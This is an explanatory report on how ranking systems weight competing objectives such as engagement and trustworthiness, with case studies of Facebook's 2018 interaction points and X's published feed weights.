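# Who sets the weights when a ranking system blends several values

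## How a ranker turns several aims into one order

A ranker scores items and puts them in order. Social media feeds, search pages, online shops and waiting lists for donated organs all depend on rankers. Most rankers serve more than one aim. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a hotel booking site. The guest wants a cheap room near the city centre. The hotel owners want as many suitable travellers as possible to see their rooms. The site takes a commission, so it gains when guests book slightly more expensive rooms, but it also has to give every hotel a fair chance of a booking, because owners who get none may leave. Usually, no single order of hotels is best for everyone.

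An objective is a single aim that a ranker uses to score items or whole rankings, such as the chance of a booking or the trustworthiness of a news source. Some objectives support each other. Jannach points to playlists where choosing songs that fit together musically also made the recommendations more accurate. When objectives conflict, many systems use a short list of numbers, called weights, to determine which one gives way and by how much. On a large platform, the company's own staff usually choose the weights.

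### From candidates to a sorted list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) outlines the common design. The group included academics and employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, and it relied partly on its members' experience because companies publish little about how they run these systems. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast and deliberately loose search then narrows the pool, which may hold billions of items, to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. Models score every candidate, and the highest scorers go on the page, often after another pass that compares the items with each other so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

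Many of the scores predict engagement, which means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms have enormous amounts of this data, but it is a flawed guide to what people value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study of X, which found that the "For You" feed treats outrage as if it were interest. Such problems are one reason platforms add other kinds of scores. Stray and colleagues mention the credibility of the source, the diversity of a playlist and whether an item tends to inspire people.

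The next step is to combine the scores. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, explain how this works on the home feed of Pinterest, a site where people save images to boards. For each request the system fetches about 2,000 items, and a model predicts several outcomes for every one of them, such as a click or a save. The ranker then computes a total for each item:

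S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wk·sk

Here s1 to sk are the item's scores on k objectives, and each weight w multiplies the score next to it. The ranker sorts the items by S and shows the top of the list. Turning several objective scores into one number is called scalarization, and this weighted sum is its most common form. Twitter's feed also used a weighted sum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes a formula that multiplies predicted probabilities by weights and adds up the results.

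Engineers like the weighted sum because it is easy to debug and they can change it without retraining the underlying model, but choosing good weights is harder. According to Zhou and colleagues, staff usually set the weights by analyzing past data and running repeated experiments on live traffic, which often takes weeks or months. Decision makers then choose between competing results without a clear view of which trade-offs were possible.

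### What a weight means

In a feed that gives engagement a weight of 3 and trustworthiness a weight of 1, an item that gains 0.1 in engagement and loses 0.3 in trustworthiness keeps the same total. One unit of engagement therefore offsets the loss of three units of trustworthiness. In a weighted sum, this exchange rate between the two objectives equals the ratio of their weights. Only the ratio affects the order, so weights of 30 and 10, or of 0.75 and 0.25, sort every list exactly as 3 and 1 do.

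The exchange rate also depends on the units. Suppose a ranker scores posts on expected replies per view, with a weight of 10, and on trustworthiness from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1. A post with 0.02 expected replies per view and a trustworthiness of 0.5 gets 0.2 points for replies and 0.5 for trustworthiness. If an engineer switches to counting replies per thousand views and leaves the weights alone, the same post gets 200 points for replies and 0.5 for trustworthiness, so trustworthiness barely affects the ranking. To restore the old order, the engineer would have to cut the weight on replies from 10 to 0.01. Multiplying a score by a number has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that number, so a person can't interpret a weight without knowing the scale of the score.

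*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a bonus that Pinterest's engineers added to each item's score based on how much people had clicked on it and saved it in the past. They tuned the size of the bonus by hand. But a new model might produce larger or smaller scores than the old one, which made the bonus relatively weaker or stronger even though nobody had changed its weight. The team ended up retraining the bonus together with the model. Weights are even harder to interpret when the values have different units. Suppose an online shop ranks products by adding expected sales in dollars to a score from 0 to 1 for how well the product matches the search, each with its own weight. The weights then both convert units and express priorities, and an outsider who saw only the weights could not separate the two.

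Even where all the scales are the same, a large weight does not guarantee a large influence. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for officials who compare policy options with the same additive formula, warns that inexperienced analysts often ask people how important each criterion is based on its name alone. A criterion like safety then gets a very high weight, even if the best and worst options barely differ on it. The handbook recommends swing weighting instead, in which the analyst asks how much it would matter to move from the worst level to the best level on each criterion and derives the weights from the answers.

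A value's weight can differ greatly from its effect on the order. Suppose the trustworthiness of the posts in a feed ranges only from 0.80 to 0.84, while their engagement ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. With a weight of 0.9 on trustworthiness and 0.1 on engagement, trustworthiness can change a post's total by at most 0.036, while engagement can change it by up to 0.08. A company could truthfully announce that trustworthiness has nine-tenths of the weight in its feed, even though engagement would mostly determine the order.

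### Three posts that no weighting can put in every order

A weighted sum also rules out some results altogether. In this example, three posts have scores for engagement and trustworthiness. Post A is popular but unreliable, post C is reliable but dull, and post B is in between. The last three columns give each post's total for three weights on engagement, with the rest of the weight on trustworthiness.

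| Post | Engagement | Trustworthiness | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

If w is the weight on engagement and 1 − w is the weight on trustworthiness, post A scores 0.2 + 0.7w, post C scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and post B scores 0.5 whatever the weights are. B beats A only if w is below 0.43, and it beats C only if w is above 0.57. No weight meets both conditions, so B never comes first. B, the balanced post, comes last under equal weights, which look like the obvious choice for someone who wants balance.

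Yet choosing B is not wasteful, because B is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on one (Ceyhan 2026, *ParetoChat*). A has more engagement than B but is less trustworthy, while C is more trustworthy but has less engagement, so all three posts are Pareto-optimal. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper from engineering design, sets out the theorem that if all the weights are positive, the option with the best weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. The converse holds only under a condition on the shape of the available options (roughly, that their boundary has no dents), and many applications do not meet it. In this example, B sits in a dent. A post halfway between A and C would score 0.55 on both objectives and beat B outright. No such post exists, but B still lies below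 the straight line from A to C, so no weighted sum can rank it first.

One solution is to apply a curve to each score before weighting it. The Government Analysis Function recommends this for criteria with diminishing returns. In its example of an emergency call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points out of 100, and going from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10. If a ranker takes the square root of each score and weights the results equally, A and C get about 0.70 each and B gets 0.71, so B comes first. Choosing this curve is also a value judgement, because it means a little more trustworthiness counts most where there is little of it.

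The handbook gives another condition for adding up weighted scores, which is that the trade-off between any two criteria must stay the same whatever the level of a third. If people answer "it depends" when the analyst asks them to compare criteria, the condition may not hold. A reader might accept a good deal of unreliability in celebrity gossip but almost none in advice about medicines, and a single trade-off for the whole feed cannot express that difference.

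### Limits and the Pareto front

Instead of weighting an objective, designers can impose a constraint, which is a floor or ceiling that one objective must respect while the ranker maximizes another. For example, if the ranker maximizes engagement with a trustworthiness floor of 0.4, B wins. Below the floor, no amount of engagement can make up for the missing trustworthiness, and above it, extra trustworthiness doesn't raise an item's rank. Someone still has to choose where to set the floor. Public bodies use the same method when they screen out options that miss an absolute minimum before scoring the rest. Companies also apply limits to the system as a whole. Stray and colleagues describe "guardrails" that cap how far later changes to a product may reduce, say, the diversity of a news feed, so that another team does not accidentally undo the improvement.

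The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal options. It contains all three of the posts, but a fourth post with 0.4 on both objectives would fall outside it, since B is better on each. Designers can also draw a front for weights, by trying many settings and plotting how each affects the objectives. Zhou and colleagues did this at Pinterest for two objectives, how often people save an image and how often they see images in a related-images view. Their software picks a pair of weights for each request from 49 combinations, and one further setting controls which of the two objectives it favours. By varying that setting, they got a curve of possible results from which managers could select a point. In live tests the method raised the share of successful sessions, a core measure at Pinterest, by 0.13 percent. There are other ways to search for the front, but with all of them someone still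 has to choose a point on it, because the front only rules out options that could be improved on one objective without losing on another. The front also covers only the objectives that somebody measured. Both of Pinterest's objectives were kinds of engagement, so a manager looking at that curve would learn nothing about trustworthiness.

### Values with no common measure

Some people would reject the whole exercise. They would argue that truth and enjoyment are different kinds of good, as are a patient's urgency and the years of life a transplant would add, and that no common unit exists for comparing them. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. On this view, an exchange rate of three to one is a fiction, and its precision makes matters worse because it looks as though someone has made a comparison that nobody can make.

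The usual reply is that a ranker has to put something at the top, and any complete order implies some trade-off, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose an editor who has never heard of weights puts B first among the three posts. The editor gives up 0.4 of engagement for 0.3 of trustworthiness by preferring B to A, and 0.4 of trustworthiness for 0.3 of engagement by preferring B to C. These are revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from what people or institutions did rather than what they say they want. Even a rule that always puts trustworthiness first and uses engagement only to break ties implies a trade-off, because it treats no gain in engagement as worth the smallest loss of trustworthiness.

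This reply seems right, but it shows only that the order has consequences for both values. It does not establish that a common measure exists, or that the editor had a good reason for the order rather than just following habit. The objection also has some practical force. The Government Analysis Function notes "outranking" methods for cases where good performance on one criterion may not make up for poor performance on another. These methods rank options without calculating an overall amount of benefit. If no measurement could establish the right exchange rate between truth and enjoyment, it matters even more who set the rate that the ranker uses.

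### Who chooses, and why anyone should accept it

Software can do much of the tuning, and on large systems it has to. Facebook's engineers reported in *piRank* (2022) that their search ranking had around 20 components, too many to weight by hand, with different components and weights for people, groups, pages and photos. But automatic tuning needs a target. Stray and colleagues point out that the designer must be able to tell whether a product is better or worse when people view more items, spend less time and report lower satisfaction. They also describe a study of Twitter that treated clicks on "see less often" as the true sign that a user disliked something, and used those clicks to estimate the value of likes, shares and other actions. In both cases people still make a value judgement, but they make it when they choose the target rather than the weights.

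People can choose the weights in several ways. By default, designers choose them. When a change makes a feed more diverse but lowers engagement, Stray and colleagues write, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. Users could set the weights for their own feeds, although only a few percent ever use most of the controls that platforms offer. A deliberating panel, a small group that studies and discusses the question, could recommend weights, and researchers have proposed "digital juries" and citizens' assemblies for platform decisions. A larger group could also vote, which requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings or weights into one.

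Stray and colleagues argue that voting cannot keep the designers' values out of a ranking system, because someone has to decide what goes on the ballot, whose preferences count, and whether there are rights that no majority may override. Preferences are also hard to establish. People may be badly informed, addicted, or used to expecting little, and some will misstate their preferences to sway the result.

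Whatever the method, whether the weights are correct is a separate question from whether they are legitimate. Weights are correct, in a modest sense, if they produce the balance intended by the people who set them. A decision is legitimate if those affected have reason to accept it even if they would have decided otherwise. If a company's engineers and a citizens' panel separately arrived at 0.6 for engagement and 0.4 for trustworthiness, the two feeds would be identical. A user who wanted more trustworthy posts might still accept the panel's version and resent the company's, because the panel heard from people like that user. Stray and colleagues similarly argue that two metrics that track an outcome equally well may not be interchangeable, since the people concerned have to accept the process as well as the result. A fair vote may also settle on weights that don't do what the voters wanted,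 for instance because nobody told them about the scales.

Stray and colleagues leave open how to get legitimate weights. Their account of how a company builds a value into its product begins after someone has decided to give that value priority, and they list the lack of an agreed process for settling trade-offs as one of the field's unsolved problems. Their list of relevant values came from earlier compilations and a workshop of about 40 people, almost all based in the United States, a bias they acknowledge. Without an agreed process, five questions help to judge any set of weights.

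1. Who decided? The Government Analysis Function separates the people whose preferences go into the weights from the experts who supply facts about the options and should keep their preferences out of it. On a platform the same engineers may do both.
2. What did they know? To choose weights sensibly, people need the scale of each score, the spread of scores among real items and some picture of the trade-offs within reach.
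3. Who was affected but absent? On the booking site this could be the hotel owners. For a news feed it includes people who never open the app but live in the society whose debates it shapes.
4. Could outsiders check the numbers? A published weight is of little use without the scale behind it. Stray and colleagues discuss independent audits, and also public change logs in which operators would record what they wanted from each change, what data they had and what they altered.
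5. Could anyone contest the choice and get it changed? Pinterest's staff can move to another point on their curve by editing one setting. A user who disagrees with them needs some way of reaching the people who control it, and some reason for those people to listen.

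## Facebook's 2018 points for likes, comments and reactions

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company's own staff setting the weights. X has at times published the weights in its feed, but Facebook does not. In 2021, however, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and news organizations obtained copies. A searchable archive at Harvard holds more than 800 of them, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The documents include the points Facebook gave to each kind of interaction from 2018, and staff arguments about whether those points were right.

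### A metric built in just over a month

In 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and wrote fewer posts about their own lives. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff never really worked out why, and feared that people might eventually stop using the site. In November the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. It then had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, draws on an internal note of 21 December 2017 to describe how the team decided.

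The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on reshares of their posts, which they saw as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The staff also analyzed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after each kind of feedback. A survey can show what people value, while the experiments measured what kept them posting, which was the problem the company faced.

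For the first half of 2018, the team settled on these points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as substantial if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words). Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures, with 30 points for an event RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invite. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

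This example compares two invented posts and assumes that interactions between friends count in full. The first is a holiday photo with 60 likes, 8 "love" reactions and 2 substantial comments, all from friends. It scores 60 + 40 + 60 = 160. The second is an article accusing a politician of lying, with 10 likes, 12 "angry" reactions, 4 plain reshares and 20 substantial comments, all between strangers. It scores 10 + 60 + 20 + 600 = 690, which the 0.3 multiplier for strangers reduces to 207. The article scores higher with 46 interactions than the photo does with 70, because strangers are arguing in its comments.

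The points vary more with the type of interaction than with closeness, which seems at odds with the team's own survey suggesting that people care more about who responds than how. A comment earns 30 times as many points as a like, while the reported multipliers lower a stranger's contribution only to about a third.

The points measured interactions after they happened, but Facebook also had to predict interactions to order a feed. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained this in *Bringing People Closer Together*, which announced the change. In a simple version of such a ranker, a 2 percent chance of a substantial comment adds 0.6 points to a post, as much as a 60 percent chance of a like. The real formula had many more factors.

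### What the company wanted and what it got

Mosseri said that the feed would favour friends and family over public content, and would also favour posts that start discussions. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others. Staff also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement, an aim that the public announcement did not mention. The two aims are compatible, and an employee in a training video cited both an ethical duty to users and business reasons.

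The change worked for a while by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell as predicted, but a November 2019 note seen by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed, along with revenue, among the measures that rose in 2018. Users found content from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer many felt that their feeds had got worse.

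Publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned they might. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News and 46 percent at Breitbart compared with the previous six months. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He said that staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. BuzzFeed had money at stake, but a Facebook researcher found much the same pattern that November. Links to BuzzFeed tended to get more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

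Political parties also said the 2018 change pushed them toward negative posts. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party estimated the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties that campaign negatively have a reason to blame Facebook.

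Outside research gives some support to the mechanism. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effects of three major changes to the feed by comparing what users saw with a statistical projection of what they would have seen without the changes. The 2018 change altered the make-up of feeds the most. The researchers suggest that controversial content probably survived the cut to Pages because it generates the interactions Facebook was trying to promote. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) argues that weights like these may also increase ideological segregation and the spread of low-quality news. Neither finding establishes how much of the change in party campaigning came from the weights.

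### The angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how the weight on one emoji changed. From 2017, Facebook counted each reaction as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and signalled a stronger response. An employee asked early on whether the weighting would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content (Nieman Lab, 2021). Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

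| When | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that the Washington Post's headline made it sound as though only anger got a bonus, when "love" got the same one. Techdirt also writes that the 2018 cut applied to "angry" alone, but Metz reports that all reactions still had equal weights in December 2019, which fits the Post's version.

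In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. The proposal depended on senior managers accepting that different emotions could have different values, and the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero after further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. The staff who drew up the July 2020 proposal had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

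After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The old weights were not Pareto-optimal on those measures, since another setting did better on some and no worse on the rest. However, the published accounts give no effect sizes, and Facebook adjusted other signals in the same period, for example by no longer counting single-character comments.

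Angry reactions also contributed a small part of the total points. The Cato Institute defends the original weights by arguing that a rarer reaction is a stronger sign of interest, and points out that people used "love" far more often than "angry". A 2020 document counted 11 billion "love" reactions a week and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points each, "love" would contribute 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion. But the angry points were concentrated on bad posts. Comments are a bigger problem, which the new emoji weights don't solve. If only those weights change, the holiday photo scores 136 and the article 189, so the article still ranks higher.

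### How far to trust the documents

A former Facebook employee cautions in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that many of the leaked pages are posts and comments by people with no part in the decisions. Anyone at the company could post about anything, and reporters often couldn't tell who had written what because names were blacked out in their copies. This is a good reason not to rely much on an employee's remark that a finding made their "heart cringe". The caution matters less for the point values and the record of launches, and Facebook confirmed that the weight on "angry" was zero.

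A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three versions of different strengths before launch. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. He is surely right, but the researchers inside Facebook were making a narrower claim, that the change rewarded people for making things worse. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes the main objective as long-term value to the user, measured by asking people which interactions were meaningful and which posts were worth their time.

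### How Meta combines objectives now

Facebook's parent company, called Meta since 2021, still combines many predictions into one score. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes more than 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed and sorts the main ones into three groups by usefulness, but doesn't give any weights. A predicted angry reaction used to raise a post's place in the feed and now lowers it. Users can ask for more or less of a kind of post, or switch to a chronological feed.

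Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the ranking score for Instagram's Explore page as a weighted sum of the chances of a click, a like and other actions, minus points for the chance that the user will ask to see less of such posts. Staff choose a goal metric and set limits on how far other metrics may fall. Software then searches for good weights by testing settings on live traffic, which can take more than a month. Instagram (2020) described a formula that instead multiplies the probability of a like by the probability that the user will not reject the post. Each probability is raised to a power, which acts as its weight. A post that the user is almost certain to reject therefore scores close to zero, even if a like is very likely.

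Surveys have gained influence on Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) reports that when its older rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. Engineers trained a model on survey answers and added its score to the final formula. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta has not published a rule for the harder case, where satisfaction rises but engagement falls. Its *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) mentions "tunable weights" between social interaction and video engagement but doesn't give their values. Meta still leads with engagement when it reports to the public on its ranking. Its *2026* (2026) cites a 7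 percent increase in views of feed and video posts. Meta has also built a tool for eliciting trade-offs and held public forums on some of its rules, but its staff still set the weights.

### Should designers choose alone?

There is a serious case for letting a ranking system's designers set the weights. They know what each score measures and how the parts interact, which an outsider could take months to learn. They can correct mistakes quickly and test changes on real users. If they choose badly, people can leave, and the company loses money. Their work also has visible benefits. According to an employee's 2018 presentation, published at Gizmodo by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off.

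The Facebook episode partly supports the point about expertise. Employees predicted the trouble with reactions, found the link to misinformation and proposed the remedy. A citizens' panel without their data would probably have missed it. But the experts also made technical mistakes. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred and a few scored as much as a billion, so a harmful post could stay at the top even after Facebook halved its score to push it down. Much of the disagreement was also over questions that technical expertise doesn't settle, such as how much anger a feed should carry. Some staff argued that anger is a core human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

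Facebook's designers could change the ranking quickly, but when they did so depended on the company's priorities. In April 2018, staff found that the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. The angry reaction, however, kept a positive weight for about three years after the first warning.

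A trial of the new weights on a small share of users could miss the shift towards outrage that followed the launch. Such a trial compares users who get the new weights with users who don't, but publishers and political parties write for both groups at once. They have little reason to change their posts until the new weights reach most of their audience.

Even with a good experiment, someone has to decide what counts as success, and this is where the conflict of interest arises. Data scientists had found that one part of the formula boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Removing it for political and health content in spring 2020 reduced the spread of falsehoods. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact",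 according to her notes. In effect, Facebook would act against misinformation only if doing so barely reduced interactions. In an undated plan to remove the same boost from all content in countries at risk of violence, Facebook staff likewise listed MSI and the number of sessions among the results to check. Another leaked Facebook document says that the public policy department also took part in reviews of major feed launches, and describes a common complaint that political considerations entered the decisions.

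The market holds Facebook to account to some extent through engagement, since people don't keep using a product they hate. Facebook feared losing its users, and when it reported its first fall in active users in 2022, its market value dropped by hundreds of billions of dollars. But users can object to a weight without leaving. In summer 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse while the count of daily users mostly improved. Someone who quits alone loses touch with the friends who stay, and the company can't tell from the departure whether the problem was the points for comments or something else. Publishers who disliked the rules were in a similar position, because their readers were on Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that later changes reduced the visibility of news again.

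The market argument fails completely for people who don't use Facebook. A Polish voter who has no account to close still lives with the campaign that a party has adapted to the feed. The stakes may be much higher elsewhere. New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes how the leak led to coverage of Facebook's role in ethnic conflicts in Ethiopia, Myanmar and the South Caucasus, although it is hard to say what part any one weight played.

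This does not mean that outsiders should choose the points for a comment. Meta's tuning software already searches for the weights once someone gives it a goal and a set of limits, and setting those is the more important job. People outside the company could set a limit on misinformation without understanding the models, but they would have to rely on Meta's staff, or on auditors with access to the data, to learn whether the feed stayed within it.

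## X's feed weights, published, withheld and published again

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's points comes from leaked documents. X, formerly Twitter, has itself published ranking code several times since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The 2023 code included weights. The releases of 2025 and early 2026 included a formula but not its weights, and X published weights again in August 2026.

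### The 2023 weights

Twitter released much of the code for its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023, but the weights were not in the main code. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* credits Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, with finding them in a readme, a text file that explains software. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, and a reply 13.5, so a 1 percent chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27 percent chance of a like. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, and a report had a weight of −369. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* also gives the last two figures.

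Sources differ on how much weight a reply gets. NYU CSMaP says a reply counts as much as 27 retweets, while Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited X's later code, say it counts as much as 27 likes, which is half that weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter updated the file once soon after the release, so the two figures may describe different versions.

Factors other than the weights also affected the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy by subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. In the feed of someone who followed both authors, a paying author's post with an initial score of 0.3 would thus rank above a non-paying author's post with a score of 1.0. NYU CSMaP reported researcher Jonathan Stray's remark that, if this counted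 as paid promotion, US regulators might require Twitter to label such posts as advertisements.

### A formula without its numbers

X rebuilt the feed and published a large update to the code in 2025. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes for developers. A release ten days later described a new ranker, Phoenix, built on the same design as Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. The readme in xAI's *x algorithm* describes a post's final score as "a weighted combination" of predicted engagements. The May release repeated this description, but neither release gave the weights.

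In the January readme, the company also announced that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the information that goes into the model. People still had to decide how much a predicted reply should count relative to a predicted like, and readers of the code could not see those weights. Musk presented the release as a win for transparency and admitted that the algorithm was "dumb". But researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the code was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

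Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, measured the problem by auditing the 2025 release, which contains about 615,000 lines of code. They completed the audit in November 2026. Starting from the finished timeline, they traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, and excluded anything the running feed never uses. Without that exclusion, they would have reported 36 false gaps, all in leftover code from 2023. They then sorted the components into four classes.

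| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The logic, but not the settings in use | The ranking weights |
| III | A call to an outside service and what comes back | The model that predicts likes and replies |
| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

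Researchers found 13 places where the running code depends on something X did not publish. One of the missing pieces was the set of weights. The code listed 30 weights, each with a default of 0.0, and X supplied the real values while the system ran. An auditor could therefore tell that X predicted replies, but not whether it rewarded them.

The release also leaves parts of Grok's role unexplained. Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post, and filters can then remove posts it has marked as spam or violent, but the release does not define spam. One annotation records whether a post leans left, right or neither. It is labelled in the code as for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. They did find an optional log that counts how many posts of each leaning a user has seen. The explicit multipliers for the blue checkmark were gone, but the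 ranking model still received each author's verification status, and nobody outside X could determine its effect.

### The August 2026 weights

On 13 August 2026, X added the working weights to the public code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, lists them in the most detail. The third column here shows each weight divided by the weight of a like.

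| Predicted action | Weight | Worth in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 | 40 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

A technical blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the same value for a like. Measured in likes, the weight of a reply had fallen from 27 to 10 since 2023, and the weight of a report from 738 to 468. This comparison is rough because different models made the predictions in the two years, and their scores may not be on the same scale.

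The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who have already done so. Many people instead took the last row to mean that one report wipes out 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk warned users in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that a single report could destroy a post. X added a correction to the code the next day. X put the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like, so on average the report term cancels less than half of what the like term adds.

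Suppose the model gives a viewer a 4 percent chance of liking a post, a 1 percent chance of replying, a 0.1 percent chance of copying the link and a 0.004 percent chance of reporting it. The post's score for that viewer, counting only these four actions, is

0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.001 − 234 × 0.00004 = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.009 = 0.081

For a second viewer who is ten times as likely to report the post but otherwise the same, the last term grows to −0.094 and the total falls just below zero. The post might appear near the top of the first viewer's feed and not at all in the second's. A copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, but in this example it adds the same amount to the total because it is one-fortieth as likely.

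Real reports matter later because the model learns from them. According to Antipov, X explains in its notes that these reports mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like those who reported the post, and that negative reactions count only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it together should therefore have little effect.

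After calculating each post's total score, the ranker multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account. It also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, to as little as a quarter of their value. It then rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Some new posts by small accounts move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Like the weights, these steps favour some posts over others, but they do not appear in the table above.

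### Which gaps the release closed

The August release included the values of the ranking weights, the largest gap that Bekavac and Mayer had found. It also confirmed the multiplier of 0.75 for strangers' posts, which the older code had given only as a default that X could override. X published the code that trains and runs Phoenix, and code for SimClusters, a system that groups accounts by shared interests. In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves.

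Outsiders who run the ranker with the artificial data that X supplied can learn how it works, but not what the production model has learned from hundreds of millions of real reactions. If that model has learned to favour authors who pay, for example, the published weights won't show it. The weights also don't show how Grok decides that a post is spam. Some settings vary between experimental groups, so the system may treat two users differently.

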